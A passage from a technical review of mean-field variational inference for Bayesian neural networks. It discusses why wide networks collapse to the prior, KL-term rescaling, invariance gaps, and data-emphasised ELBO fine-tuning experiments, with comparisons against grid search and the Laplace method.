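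**Step 1: a given KL divergence moves the predictions less in a wider network.** A mean-field q treats the weights as independent, so the mean prediction splits into products:

E_q[f(x)] = (1/√M) Σ_j E_q[v_j] E_q[g(u_j·x/√n + b_j)].

If a unit's incoming weights and bias all have mean zero, its input is as likely to be positive as negative, and an odd g averages to zero. For a unit to contribute to the mean prediction, q must therefore move both its output weight and its incoming parameters away from zero. Each term in the sum is at most proportional to the product of these two movements. The KL divergence contains half the sum of the squares of all the means, which limits the total of the products. For a slope of at most 1, this gives

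|E_q[f(x)]| ≤ KL(q ‖ prior) √(1 + |x|²/n) / √M.

If the KL divergence stays bounded, the predictive variance also approaches the prior's at a rate of 1/√M, by a similar but longer argument.

**The second step is to bound the KL divergence independently of width.** For the best q, the KL divergence is at most the gain in expected log-likelihood over the prior. This gain stays bounded because the prior's predictions converge to those of a Gaussian process as M grows. Together with the first step, this means that the mean and variance of q's predictions converge to the prior's.

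With Gaussian noise, the expected log-likelihood depends only on the mean and variance of the predictions at the training inputs. Both converge to their values under the prior as the network widens, so the gain in expected log-likelihood over the prior shrinks to zero. This gain is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the prior, so the divergence also shrinks to zero, and q converges to the prior as a joint distribution over all the weights.

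Coker and colleagues prove the first two steps for some other likelihoods, including the logistic likelihood used in classification. The mean and variance of the network's output then converge to the prior's, but convergence of the full distribution remains a conjecture.

The first step also explains why the random-features regression behaves differently. Its features are fixed functions of the input whose values do not average to zero, so moving the output weights is enough to change the mean prediction. Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021) draw the same contrast in an earlier version for one hidden layer, *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*. A random-features model can gain features without further penalty, but a network's KL term grows whenever it adapts the incoming weights of another unit. They also suggest that cold posteriors may work by undoing this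 excessive penalty.

### Experiments with increasing width

The simplest test used two observations, with labels of −1 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1, and a noise variance of 0.025. At each width, Coker and colleagues trained ten networks with one hidden layer. Above a width of about 1,000, the mean prediction stayed within roughly 0.01 of the prior mean of zero everywhere between the two points. By contrast, the exact posterior at infinite width, which is a Gaussian process, fitted both observations.

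The theory guarantees such a close match only at far larger widths. For these two observations, with the error function (a smooth odd function much like tanh) as activation and no output bias, the KL term is at most about 64 nats. The slope of the error function reaches about 1.13, so the limit in the inequality above must be multiplied by that factor. At a width of 1,000, the mean prediction could be as large as about 3.2, which is larger than the labels. The inequality would guarantee a value below 0.01 only at a width of about 100 million.

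Coker and colleagues also trained tanh networks on two real datasets, which record the strength of concrete (1,030 examples) and the properties of fresh concrete in a slump test (103 examples). As the width increased, the mean prediction moved closer to the prior's and the test error rose. The prior and the noise level were fixed, so this underfitting did not come from learning poor hyperparameters, unlike the underfitting in the previous section's regression.

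The mean-field family contains better approximations. Coker and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Foong and colleagues that, with two hidden layers and enough units, a mean-field q can match any pattern of predictive means and variances. Maximising the ELBO does not select these approximations in a wide network with an odd activation, because their KL terms are too large.

### How wide a network has to be

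The theorem holds the dataset fixed while the width grows. In practice, larger networks often come with more data, which raises the ceiling on the KL term in proportion to N. For L hidden layers, the bound on the mean prediction grows as the KL term to the power (L + 1)/2, divided by √M. The bound therefore goes to zero only if

N^(L+1)/M → 0.

With 1,000 examples, M has to be much larger than a million for one hidden layer and much larger than a trillion for three. Having many more weights than labels is not enough for the guarantee. With one hidden layer, D is proportional to M, so D must be much larger than N².

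It is unclear whether depth delays the collapse or only weakens the proof. For linear networks, Coker and colleagues show that at a given KL divergence the mean converges to a constant at a rate of M^(−L/2), which is faster for deeper networks. For nonlinear activations, they construct a mean-field q that achieves only the slower rate of 1/√M. That q does not maximise the ELBO, so the optimal q might still converge faster.

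### A counterexample with ReLU

Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. ReLU is not odd, and its average output is positive even when the incoming weights follow the prior. A network can therefore change its mean prediction by adjusting only the output weights.

Suppose that q gives each output weight a mean of c/√M and leaves everything else at the prior. The M squared means add up to c², so the KL divergence is c²/2 at any width. For a network with one input, one hidden layer and no output bias, the mean prediction becomes

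c √((1 + x²)/(2π)).

This function does not flatten as the network widens. Coker and colleagues use this idea to prove that for ReLU, and essentially any other common activation that is not an odd function plus a constant, there is a dataset on which the best q does not return to the prior.

Their example has labels of 8.24 at x = 0 and 11.66 at x = 1, with a noise variance of 0.00234. The ratio of the labels is almost exactly √2, as the formula requires. Setting c to about 20.7 fits both labels and adds about 213 nats to the KL term, but it raises the expected log-likelihood by more than 43,000 nats. When Coker and colleagues trained networks with 4,096,000 hidden units on this dataset, the ReLU network followed the data, while one with an error-function activation returned to the prior.

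The ReLU network did much worse on the two observations at ±1, where its predictions closely resembled the prior's. The function above has the same value at x = −1 and x = 1, so it cannot fit two labels with opposite signs. Wider ReLU networks also fitted the other datasets less well, but Coker and colleagues could not tell whether they were converging to the prior. The general theorem does not apply to ReLU networks, but switching to ReLU does not reliably prevent underfitting.

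### Rescaling the KL term

Huix, Majewski and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer that divide the sum over hidden units by M instead of √M. They prove that, with this scaling, the KL divergence between the best mean-field q and the prior goes to zero for ReLU as well as odd activations, and for classification as well as regression.

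This is consistent with the ReLU counterexample. When the network divides its output by the width M, a fixed change in that output requires each output weight to move by a fixed amount c. The KL term is then Mc²/2, which grows with M.

The new scaling also makes the variance of the network's output under the prior shrink as 1/M, so almost every draw from a very wide network's prior gives an output close to zero. These draws all have nearly the same likelihood, so even the exact posterior returns to the prior in this limit. In the work of Coker and colleagues, the restricted q causes the failure, but here the prior alone would be enough to cause it.

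To keep both terms in play, Huix and colleagues multiply the KL term by

η = τN/M,

where τ is a positive constant. The reason for this choice becomes clear after dividing the objective by N:

(1/N) E_q[ln p(y | w)] − τ (1/M) Σ_j KL_j.

Here KL_j is the KL divergence for all the weights of hidden unit j. The first term is the average fit per example, and the second is τ times the average KL divergence per unit, so adding units no longer makes the second term dominate. Huix and colleagues prove that this objective converges to a limit that does not depend on M, with an error of at most a constant divided by M. If η shrinks more slowly than 1/M, the KL term dominates as the network widens and q underfits. If η shrinks faster, the fit term dominates and the network can overfit.

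Multiplying the KL term by η is equivalent to multiplying the log-likelihood by

κ = 1/η = M/(τN).

A hidden unit with n inputs and c outputs has n + c weights, so D = (n + c)M and

κ = D / (τ(n + c)N).

For a given number of inputs and outputs, κ therefore scales as D/N, and it equals D/N when τ = 1/(n + c). The theorem leaves τ free, so it does not single out this value. It also covers only one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the number of weights between two hidden layers grows as M², so scaling κ with the number of units is no longer the same as scaling it with the number of weights.

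*Law of Large Numbers for Bayesian two-layer Neural Network* (Descours, Huix and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis from the objective to training. It covers regression with one hidden layer and, in effect, sets τ = 1. As the width grows, the distribution of the units' parameters approaches a fixed path during training, and both the fit term and the KL term continue to influence it. The standard algorithm, which draws random weights for every unit at each step, has the same limiting path as an idealised version that uses exact averages. So does an algorithm that needs less computation because it draws only two random vectors per step for the whole network. In a small test, networks with 300 units behaved much like the limit.

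Descours, Huix and colleagues (2024), in *Central Limit Theorem for Bayesian Neural Network trained with Variational Inference*, show that the algorithm that needs less computation fluctuates more around this path, though in their experiments the computation saved outweighed the extra noise. Whether training reaches the best q remains open.

### Sweeps of the multiplier

Huix and colleagues tested values of τ from 0.001 to 100 on two image classification tasks. They trained a network with one hidden layer on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. They also trained ResNet-20, a convolutional network with 20 layers, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has images of ten kinds of objects and animals. They repeated each run five times and averaged the predictions of 50 weight samples.

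For both networks, large values of τ gave low accuracy and a high NLL, as expected when q stays close to the prior, while small values gave high accuracy and a low NLL. MNIST images have 784 pixels and ten classes, so κ = D/N corresponds to τ = 1/794, or about 0.0013, near the lower end of the sweep.

The ECE was low for small τ, where the networks were confident and usually right, and for large τ, where they were unsure and often wrong. At intermediate values, confidence fell faster than accuracy as τ increased, so the networks were underconfident and the ECE rose. A low ECE alone therefore does not show that a network has learned from its data.

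Huix and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on 5,000 photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. With a very small τ, the networks gave confident predictions for CIFAR-10 test images and a wide range of confidence levels for the house numbers. With a very large τ, confidence was low for all images and did not distinguish the two kinds.

The ResNet-20 results suggest that the balance between the two terms matters outside the theorem's setting, but they do not test the predicted scaling. Testing it would require training networks of several widths and checking whether the same τ works for all of them. Huix and colleagues varied the number of weights in an untrained network with one hidden layer. Without rescaling, one term came to dominate as the network grew, but with η = τN/M the terms stayed balanced. This confirms the arithmetic but does not measure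 prediction quality.

### A posterior that does not concentrate

As more labels arrive, an ordinary posterior narrows along the directions that the data constrain, but Huix and colleagues warn that their rescaled q does not. The log-likelihood is a sum of N terms and κ = M/(τN), so all the labels together carry the weight of M/τ examples, however many there are. As N increases, the objective per example approaches a fixed limit, and q settles at a fixed width.

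The same is true of κ = D/N, which gives the whole dataset the weight of D examples. In the regression model, the best variance at this setting did not depend on N, so a variance of this kind cannot reflect how much data the model was trained on.

In the limit studied by Huix and colleagues, the output is an average over M independent units, so different draws from q give almost the same predictions when M is large. Training then amounts to ordinary loss minimisation with a penalty, and averaging over weight samples changes the predictions very little. Huix and colleagues therefore advise caution in interpreting the resulting uncertainty, even though accuracy, NLL and ECE compare well with those of conventionally trained networks.

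### Many weight settings for the same function

Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, propose an explanation for why a mean-field q with good predictions has such a large KL term. Many different weight settings produce the same function. For instance, the output stays the same if two hidden units are swapped along with all their weights, or, with an odd activation, if all the weights into and out of a unit change sign. It also stays the same if the weights shift in any direction that preserves the weighted sums in the network.

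The exact posterior covers all these equivalent settings in proportion to their prior probability. A mean-field q with good predictions usually concentrates around one of them. Kurle and colleagues compare such a q with a second distribution, q_mix, built by averaging the approximate likelihood within q over all the equivalent settings. Under conditions that hold for exchanges of units and for shifts, q and q_mix have the same expected log-likelihood. The ELBO of q is nevertheless lower, and the difference is exactly

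KL(q ‖ q_mix).

Kurle and colleagues call this the invariance gap. If q returns to the prior, so does q_mix, and the gap disappears. The ordinary ELBO therefore penalises a q that concentrates on one of many equivalent settings, even though this doesn't harm its predictions.

They calculate the size of the gap in a linear model that predicts the average of D weights. As in the diagonal-line regression, the data constrain only one direction. The prior variance of each weight grows with D, so the prior over the average stays the same. With ten observations equal to 1, a prior variance of 1 for the average and a noise variance of 0.059, the exact posterior variance of the average is about 0.006 for any D. The best mean-field q gives a variance of 0.055 with ten weights and 0.85 with a thousand, although its mean remains exact.

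In this model, the mean-field family contains a q with exactly the right predictions. Its variance for each weight is the prior variance divided by about 172. However, its invariance gap grows by about 2.1 nats per weight, while the ceiling on the KL term stays at about 171 nats. The gap is never larger than the KL term, so with more than about 83 weights this q cannot have the highest ELBO.

Raising κ does not change the gap, but it gives the fit term enough weight to outweigh it. A more direct remedy would be to calculate the gap and subtract it from the KL term, which would leave the likelihood unweighted, so that each label counts once. Kurle and colleagues can do this for the linear model but know of no efficient method for networks. They describe the relevant shifts for each layer of a network but report no experiments with trained networks.

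The invariance gap also cannot fully explain why the mean collapses. ReLU networks have interchangeable hidden units too, yet the ReLU counterexample does not return to the prior. The q in that example gives every unit the same distribution, so exchanging units leaves q unchanged and creates no gap. With an odd activation, such a q can still satisfy the ELBO's ceiling, but its mean prediction vanishes as the network widens, by the first step of the proof.

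### Changing the family or limiting the width

A q with correlated weights could represent the directions that the data do not constrain, but a full covariance matrix for D weights has about D²/2 distinct entries. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates that fitting such a q for wider networks would take at least a hundred times as long as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling algorithm that approximates the exact posterior much more closely. It recommends combining the sigmoid with mean-field inference only for tasks that a network of limited width can handle.

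*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the number of random quantities instead. It writes each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and applies variational inference to their entries. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a rank of 10, the KL term then covers 20,000 entries instead of a million weights. Weights that depend on the same entry become correlated, so the theorem of Coker and colleagues, which assumes independent weights, does not apply to this family. But the thin matrices have their own invariances, because many pairs have the same product, so having fewer random entries does not by itself rule out a return to the prior.

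## Fine-tuning pretrained classifiers on few labels

People with only a few hundred or a few thousand labels rarely train a large network from random weights. Instead, they fine-tune a network already trained on a much larger dataset, adjusting its weights to the new task. D is then in the millions and N is small, but the starting weights are good. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, proposed the multiplier κ = D/N for this setting. In 2026 Harvey and colleagues extended the experiments to more datasets and architectures.

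Fine-tuning needs a penalty against overfitting, and practitioners usually choose its strength by grid search. They train a separate network for each candidate strength on four-fifths of the labels, compare the networks on the remaining fifth, and retrain on all the labels with the best strength. This takes many runs, and a fifth of a small dataset is a lot to hold back. They also have to choose a range to search. For one popular method, the published range is 1 to 10¹⁰ in one paper and 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ in another. Maximising the evidence would avoid all three problems, so Harvey and colleagues asked whether they could use the ELBO in place of the evidence.

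### Three priors for a pretrained backbone

Each network has a backbone with F weights w, which turns an image or a text into a list of features, and a linear classifier, the head, which turns the features into class probabilities. The backbone weights start at their pretrained values μ, while the head is new. For a ten-class ResNet-50, F is about 23.5 million and the head has 20,490 weights, including one constant per class, so D is only slightly larger than F.

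The head's weights V have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance λ_V. For the backbone, Harvey and colleagues compare three priors from earlier work, all with a learnable scale λ. L2-zero is ordinary weight decay, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance λ for each weight, so the pretrained values serve only as a starting point. L2-SP (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) centres the prior on μ instead. PTYL, or "Pre-Train Your Loss" (Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2022), is also centred on μ but has covariance λΣ, where Σ is an estimate of how precisely the original task determined each weight and of some of the correlations between weights.

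Training a single weight vector under one of these priors adds a squared penalty with strength 1/λ to the loss, so choosing the regularisation strength is the same as choosing the prior variance.

The approximate posterior q is an isotropic Gaussian with means w̄ and V̄ and one standard deviation σ for backbone and head together.

### A formula for the best prior variance

The backbone's prior variance λ appears in only one part of the objective, the KL divergence for the backbone. Under L2-SP, let Δ = w̄ − μ be the move away from the pretrained values. Adding up the single-weight formula over F weights gives

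KL = ½ [Fσ²/λ + ‖Δ‖²/λ − F + F ln(λ/σ²)].

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ* = σ² + ‖Δ‖²/F.

The best prior variance is the average squared distance between the weights drawn from q and the pretrained weights. The formula also holds for L2-zero, with w̄ in place of Δ, and for the head, with V̄ and the number of head weights. For PTYL it becomes [σ² tr(Σ⁻¹) + ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ]/F. The multiplier κ affects only the likelihood term, so it appears in none of these expressions and can change the learned λ only by changing σ and Δ.

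At λ*, the first two terms in the brackets add up to F and cancel the third, which leaves

KL = (F/2) ln(1 + ‖Δ‖²/(Fσ²)).

With the earlier fixed prior, narrowing q could add several nats per weight to the KL divergence. Here the prior narrows along with q, so the divergence is zero for any σ if the means stay at μ. It increases only when the means move, and the increase depends on how far they move relative to σ√F, the typical length of the random noise that q adds to the backbone.

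### How far the weights can move

The ceiling on the KL term from the first section depended on how badly the prior predicts. Learned prior variances allow a cleaner comparison. Leave the backbone at μ, set the head's means to zero, and let σ and both prior variances shrink towards zero together. Then q equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero, and the network gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. The objective for this trivial model is −κN ln C. The best q must do at least as well, and the log-likelihood of class labels is never above zero, so

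KL ≤ κN ln C.

With 1,000 labels from ten classes and κ = 1, the right-hand side is 2,303 nats. For F = 23.5 million, the KL formula then limits ‖Δ‖ to about 68σ. The noise is about 4,850σ long, at least 71 times as long as Δ. The table gives the limit for the four sizes of training set that Harvey and colleagues drew from CIFAR-10, and the multiplier they recommend.

| Labels N | Longest move at κ = 1 | κ = D/N |
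|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21σ | 235,000 |
| 1,000 | 68σ | 23,500 |
| 10,000 | 215σ | 2,350 |
| 50,000 | 481σ | 470 |

Fine-tuning can still work when the move is short relative to the noise, because the noise along the direction of the move has a standard deviation of only σ, and a shift of 68σ is large by comparison. The damage comes from noise in the millions of other directions. For small σ, the noise raises the expected loss by about σ²/2 times the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the weights. A smaller σ would reduce this increase, but it would also shrink the limit on the move in proportion to σ.

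The head has a similar limit. Even if all 2,303 nats went to the head, its means could have a total length of at most about 72σ. A head whose means have a total length of 1 would therefore need a σ of at least 0.014, and because q has only one σ, every backbone weight would get the same noise.

Giving the backbone its own standard deviation would break this link. The backbone's noise and prior variance could then both shrink to nearly zero without adding to the KL term, leaving a linear classifier on fixed features. A ResNet-50 used this way, with its regularisation strength chosen by grid search, reached 74.5 per cent accuracy from 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels. Some of the underfitting described below may therefore come from sharing one σ between backbone and head. Harvey and colleagues chose a single variance for simplicity and suggested separate ones as future work.

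At κ = D/N the ceiling rises to D ln C. Since D is almost equal to F, the KL formula gives

‖Δ‖²/(Fσ²) ≤ C² − 1,

which is about 99 for ten classes, whatever N and D are. The move can now be up to ten times as long as the noise, or about 48,000σ for ResNet-50.

Dividing the data-emphasised ELBO by D shows what it trades off. Apart from a very small term for the head, the result is

(average log-likelihood per label) − ½ ln(1 + ‖Δ‖²/(Fσ²)).

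Moving the weights by a distance equal to the length of the noise incurs a penalty of 0.35 nats per label, whether there are 100 labels or 50,000. Under the ordinary ELBO, the penalty per label falls as the number of labels grows. Huix and colleagues warned that the penalty per label in their rescaled objective also stays constant. This suggests that the method should compare less well with grid search on large datasets, where grid search can choose a weaker penalty.

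### The training procedure

Harvey and colleagues train with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, in these steps:

1. Start the backbone's means at μ and pick an initial learning rate.
2. Take a batch of 128 examples and draw one set of weights from q.
3. Compute κ times the estimated log-likelihood of the training set, minus the KL divergence, and use the gradient to update w̄, V̄ and σ.
4. Set λ and λ_V to their best values with the formula above, and return to step 2.
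5. After 6,000 steps, estimate the objective on the training set from ten draws of the weights.

They repeat this for four learning rates and keep the run with the highest data-emphasised ELBO. No step uses a validation set. The learning rate and any discrete choices still need separate runs because the objective has no gradient with respect to them.

The batch normalisation layers in ResNet-50 can interfere with the last step. They rescale the signals inside the network using a mean and variance, which come from the current batch during training and from stored running averages afterwards. The two modes can give quite different values of the objective on the same training set. Harvey and colleagues recommend comparing runs in the test-time mode, with the stored averages.

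On test images, a single network with the mean weights was about as accurate as an average over ten draws from q. Averaging over weights therefore contributes little to the accuracy figures below. The method mainly uses q to set the regularisation strength during training.

### The model with the higher ELBO

In the central experiment, Harvey and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels. The q fitted by maximising the ordinary ELBO classified 28.6 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 87.3 per cent for the q fitted by maximising the data-emphasised ELBO. They then held each q fixed and computed both objectives over a wide range of values for λ and λ_V, keeping the two equal. The ordinary ELBO was higher for the less accurate model, while the data-emphasised ELBO was higher for the more accurate one.

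The worse model had a test NLL of 2.30, which is ln 10 to two decimal places. It gave all ten classes nearly equal probabilities, much like the trivial model used above to derive the ceiling, although its top-ranked class was correct more often than chance. The training record is consistent with this, since at κ = 1 the KL term shrank towards zero while the fit term did not visibly improve.

Blundell and colleagues failed to learn the prior by gradient, and blamed how quickly a prior with few parameters adapts to poor initial weights. In this experiment, both runs reset the prior variances to their best values at every step, so the prior adapted as fast as it could, yet the run with κ = D/N still reached 87.3 per cent. Fast adaptation may do more harm when training starts from random weights, as theirs did. The comparison between the two fixed q's involves no training, so optimisation cannot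 explain why the ELBO is higher for the worse one.

### A tighter bound with 50 samples

The ELBO might prefer the worse model because it is a loose bound on the evidence. Harvey and colleagues tested a tighter one, the importance-weighted bound of Burda and colleagues. It draws S weight vectors from q and averages the ratios before taking the logarithm:

E[ ln (1/S) Σ_s p(y | w_s) p(w_s) / q(w_s) ].

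Here w stands for all the weights, including the head's. With S = 1 this is the ELBO. Under mild conditions, it rises towards ln p(y) as S increases.

With S = 50 samples, the new bound was slightly higher than the ELBO for each q, but it still ranked the model with 28.6 per cent accuracy higher. Multiplying the likelihood by D/N inside the new bound reversed the ranking. Each sample requires a pass through the network for every training image, so Harvey and colleagues regard 50 as near the limit of what is computationally practical.

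We can learn little about the evidence itself from this result. In the limit of many samples, the bound depends on the prior variances but no longer on q, so two q's compared at the same prior variances should receive the same score. After 50 samples their scores were still far apart, so at least one was a poor estimate of ln p(y). The number of samples needed grows roughly exponentially with the gap in nats, which can be very large in a network with millions of weights. In an early draft of their paper, Harvey and colleagues interpreted the experiment as a sign that the looseness of the bound was not the whole problem. In the published version, they propose looseness as the likely cause and conclude only that 50 samples do not fix it.

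The exact regression model is better evidence on this point, because its excess penalty came entirely from the restricted covariance of q. Nobody has computed the marginal likelihood of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 accurately enough to check whether the same is true of that model.

### Varying the multiplier

To test whether κ = D/N is a good choice, Harvey and colleagues tried values of κ spanning several orders of magnitude, using L2-SP and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent image classifier. They used CIFAR-10 and two smaller datasets, Flower-102 (102 kinds of flowers) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (37 breeds of cats and dogs). They report that κ = D/N gave competitive accuracy on all three and was far better than κ = 1.

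The recommended multiplier changes by a factor of 500 between 100 and 50,000 labels, so the sweep is a fair test of how it should depend on N. Every run used the same architecture, so the dependence on D remains untested. Calling the recommended multiplier "competitive" also allows for others that do as well or better. In the regression model, nothing special happened at D/N as κ increased, and the sweep gives no reason to think fine-tuning is different.

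### Accuracy against grid search and the Laplace method

The main alternative for learning prior variances by gradient is the Laplace method that Immer and colleagues published in 2021. It fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, using the curvature of the loss there, and estimates the log evidence from that Gaussian. To limit computation, the version in the comparison treats the weights as independent but gives each its own variance. Each cell of the table gives test accuracy in per cent and then NLL for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training sets.

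| Prior and method | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-SP, grid search | 69.0 / 0.94 | 88.7 / 0.40 | 95.4 / 0.15 | 97.3 / 0.09 |
| L2-SP, Laplace | 35.0 / 2.30 | 72.0 / 1.18 | 76.4 / 0.78 | 94.1 / 0.18 |
| L2-SP, data-emphasised ELBO | 69.9 / 1.01 | 88.5 / 0.44 | 95.1 / 0.24 | 96.8 / 0.12 |
| L2-zero, grid search | 67.7 / 0.97 | 87.7 / 0.41 | 94.6 / 0.19 | 97.0 / 0.10 |
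| L2-zero, Laplace | 67.5 / 1.05 | 88.2 / 0.46 | 95.1 / 0.20 | 96.9 / 0.12 |
| L2-zero, data-emphasised ELBO | 62.3 / 2.76 | 87.1 / 0.54 | 91.3 / 0.39 | 92.9 / 0.28 |

With L2-SP, the data-emphasised ELBO stayed within one point of grid search's accuracy at every size. The pattern is similar for the other image tasks. Across three architectures (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer ViT-B/16) and eight training sets for each, the data-emphasised ELBO was more accurate than grid search or less than one point behind in 19 of 24 cases. Four of the five exceptions were on Flower-102, with only five or ten labels per class. The largest gap was for ViT-B/16 trained on 510 flower images, where it reached 80.5 per cent and grid search reached 85.8.

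The method did best on text. Harvey and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to sort news articles into four topics. Their method had higher accuracy than grid search at all four training-set sizes, from 87.8 against 85.1 per cent with 400 articles to 94.4 against 93.4 per cent with 120,000. The NLLs they report for this dataset cannot be averages in nats per article. Each misclassified article contributes at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so grid search's error rate of 10.6 per cent with 4,000 articles implies an average of at least 0.07, but the reported figure is 0.03.

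PTYL gave almost the same results as L2-SP, so its more detailed covariance added little. The source of the pretrained weights made a much larger difference. On 370 pet images, PTYL with the data-emphasised ELBO reached 87.5 per cent accuracy with weights pretrained with supervision, but only 56.6 per cent with weights pretrained without labels.

Whether the data-emphasised ELBO outperformed the Laplace method depended on the prior. With L2-SP, the data-emphasised ELBO had higher accuracy and lower NLL in all 16 comparisons on ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. On ResNet-50, the Laplace method sometimes collapsed in the same way as the ordinary ELBO. Its NLL was 2.30 with 100 CIFAR-10 images and 4.62 with 510 flower images, the values for uniform guessing among 10 and 102 classes. With L2-zero, the Laplace method was more accurate on all eight training sets. One possible reason for the difference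 is that an L2-SP run starts with the backbone at the prior's mean, so a very narrow prior fits the weights well from the first step, while an L2-zero run starts far from its prior's mean.

Harvey and colleagues also compared their method, the data-emphasised ELBO, with a 2022 method by Lotfi and colleagues that scores a model by the probability it gives to part of the training data after learning from the rest. This makes the score less sensitive to a poor prior, but the method cannot adjust hyperparameters by gradient and needs a separate run for each candidate. In Harvey and colleagues' experiments, it did no better overall than the data-emphasised ELBO when combined with the same diagonal Laplace approximation.

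### Where the time goes

For L2-SP with 50,000 labels, grid search took 88.5 hours and the data-emphasised ELBO took 2.2. A single run took about as long with either method (37 and 33 minutes), but grid search needed 144 runs to cover six candidate strengths for the backbone, six for the head and four learning rates, while the data-emphasised ELBO needed only four. For PTYL, the times were 148.7 and 2.4 hours. The Laplace method also needs four runs, but each took about 70 minutes, for a total of 4.7 hours.

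The size of the saving therefore depends on the size of the grid. In the 2024 experiments, Harvey and colleagues searched only six regularisation settings for L2-SP, which took 16 hours and 15 minutes against 2 hours and 36 minutes, or about six times as long instead of forty. The larger grid raised grid search's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 points with 1,000 labels and by less than one point at the other training set sizes, so a user short of time could have skipped most of it.

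The data-emphasised ELBO has a clearer advantage when computation time is tightly limited. With 100 CIFAR-10 labels and four hours of computation, it made ConvNeXt-Tiny at least five percentage points more accurate than any alternative did, for each of three training sets. Grid search ended 1.5 points ahead when it had enough time to finish.

### Probabilities and calibration

The results are weaker for predicted probabilities than for accuracy. In the 24 image comparisons with L2-SP, the data-emphasised ELBO had a higher NLL than grid search in 18, a lower one in five, and the same in one. For example, with 10,000 CIFAR-10 labels on ResNet-50, accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but the NLL was 0.24, compared with 0.15 for grid search. This is partly because grid search picks the regularisation strength with the lowest NLL on the validation set.

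Harvey and colleagues compared the calibration of the variational methods and the Laplace method on CIFAR-10, but gave no figures for grid search. With L2-SP and 1,000 labels, the ECE of ResNet-50 was 5.5 per cent for the data-emphasised ELBO, 26.1 for the ordinary ELBO and 32.4 for the Laplace method. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, the three values were 3.5, 43.9 and 10.8. A model that gives every class a probability near 10 per cent but is right 28.6 per cent of the time has an ECE of about 18.6, so much of the ordinary ELBO's poor calibration is probably underconfidence. With 50,000 labels, the differences were small. The ECE of ResNet-50 was 1.8 for both the data-emphasised ELBO and the Laplace method, and 2.3 for the ordinary ELBO.

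### Why L2-zero does worse

With L2-zero and 50,000 labels, the data-emphasised ELBO reached 92.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.0 per cent for grid search. The prior cannot explain this gap, since grid search used the same prior and the Laplace method reached 96.9 per cent with it. With 100 labels, the NLL was 2.76, worse than the 2.30 of a model that assigns equal probability to every class, so the network must have been confidently wrong on many images.

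The KL formula suggests a reason for the gap at large N. Under L2-zero, Δ is the whole vector of backbone weights, not just their change from μ. For ten classes, the limit ‖w̄‖²/(Fσ²) ≤ 99 means σ must be at least a tenth of the typical size of a weight. More labels don't lower this minimum, because the limit doesn't depend on N. Under L2-SP, σ only has to be at least a tenth of the typical change in a weight during fine-tuning, which can be far smaller than the weight itself.

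If this explanation is right, the shortfall should shrink with a larger κ, or with a separate σ for each layer. The published sweep of κ covers only L2-SP, so it can't confirm or rule out the explanation. In practice, when pretrained weights are available, it is better to centre this method's prior on them.

### The case for D/N

Harvey and colleagues gave two justifications for the data-emphasised ELBO besides its results. One is that it remains a lower bound on the evidence of the actual dataset. The probability of a class label is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and multiplying it by a number above 1 cannot raise the objective. This argument holds for classification but not for regression, where the likelihood is a density and can exceed 1.

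The argument applies equally to every κ of at least 1, so it gives no reason to choose D/N. The bound also becomes extremely loose. If a network's average log-likelihood is −0.1 nats per label, the fit term for 1,000 labels is −100 at κ = 1 and −2.35 million at κ = 23,500. Harvey and colleagues reply that the bound's value matters less than which prior variances it favours. That is reasonable, but then being a bound cannot be what makes the objective work, because the equivalent version with a reduced KL term favours the same variances and is not a lower bound.

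Their other justification is that the multiplier amounts to observing κ copies of every example. This describes the formula accurately, but it is a weak reason to trust the outcome, because treating copies as new evidence can change which of two models is favoured.

With the two coin models from the first section, ten tosses with six heads favour the fair coin over the flexible model by a factor of 2.3. Counting each toss 100 times gives 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, which favours the flexible model by a factor of about 22 million. The evidence favours the simpler model only when the data don't clearly distinguish the two, and copying makes the distinction look clear without adding any information. A multiplier of 23,500 is far larger than the 100 used here. It may still improve the choice of prior variance, because the isotropic q biases the ordinary ELBO so far in the other direction, but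 the two errors aren't guaranteed to cancel.

The regression lemma and a theorem by Huix and colleagues give better theoretical support for D/N. In the lemma, this multiplier keeps the variance of q below the prior variance, however large D becomes. The theorem gives the same scaling for networks with one hidden layer. Neither result covers a pretrained network with dozens of layers. Harvey and colleagues say that the recommendation needs further support beyond the models they studied, and they only conjecture that it would work with a separate variance for each weight.

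## Variational training of large networks from scratch

Several groups have trained large image classifiers and language models from scratch with the variational objective, reaching accuracy close to that of ordinary optimisers. This looks like a harder test than starting from pretrained weights, as in the previous section, because the network has to learn all its features through that objective. The theorems on wide networks don't rule out these results, because they describe the q with the highest ELBO, and training may stop at a different q.

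Researchers have kept such networks from underfitting by raising κ, by choosing the prior variance and the initial variance of q, or by giving distributions to only a small share of the weights. Many methods combine these techniques, so a good result doesn't by itself show that the ordinary ELBO favours a good network.

### Noisy natural gradient

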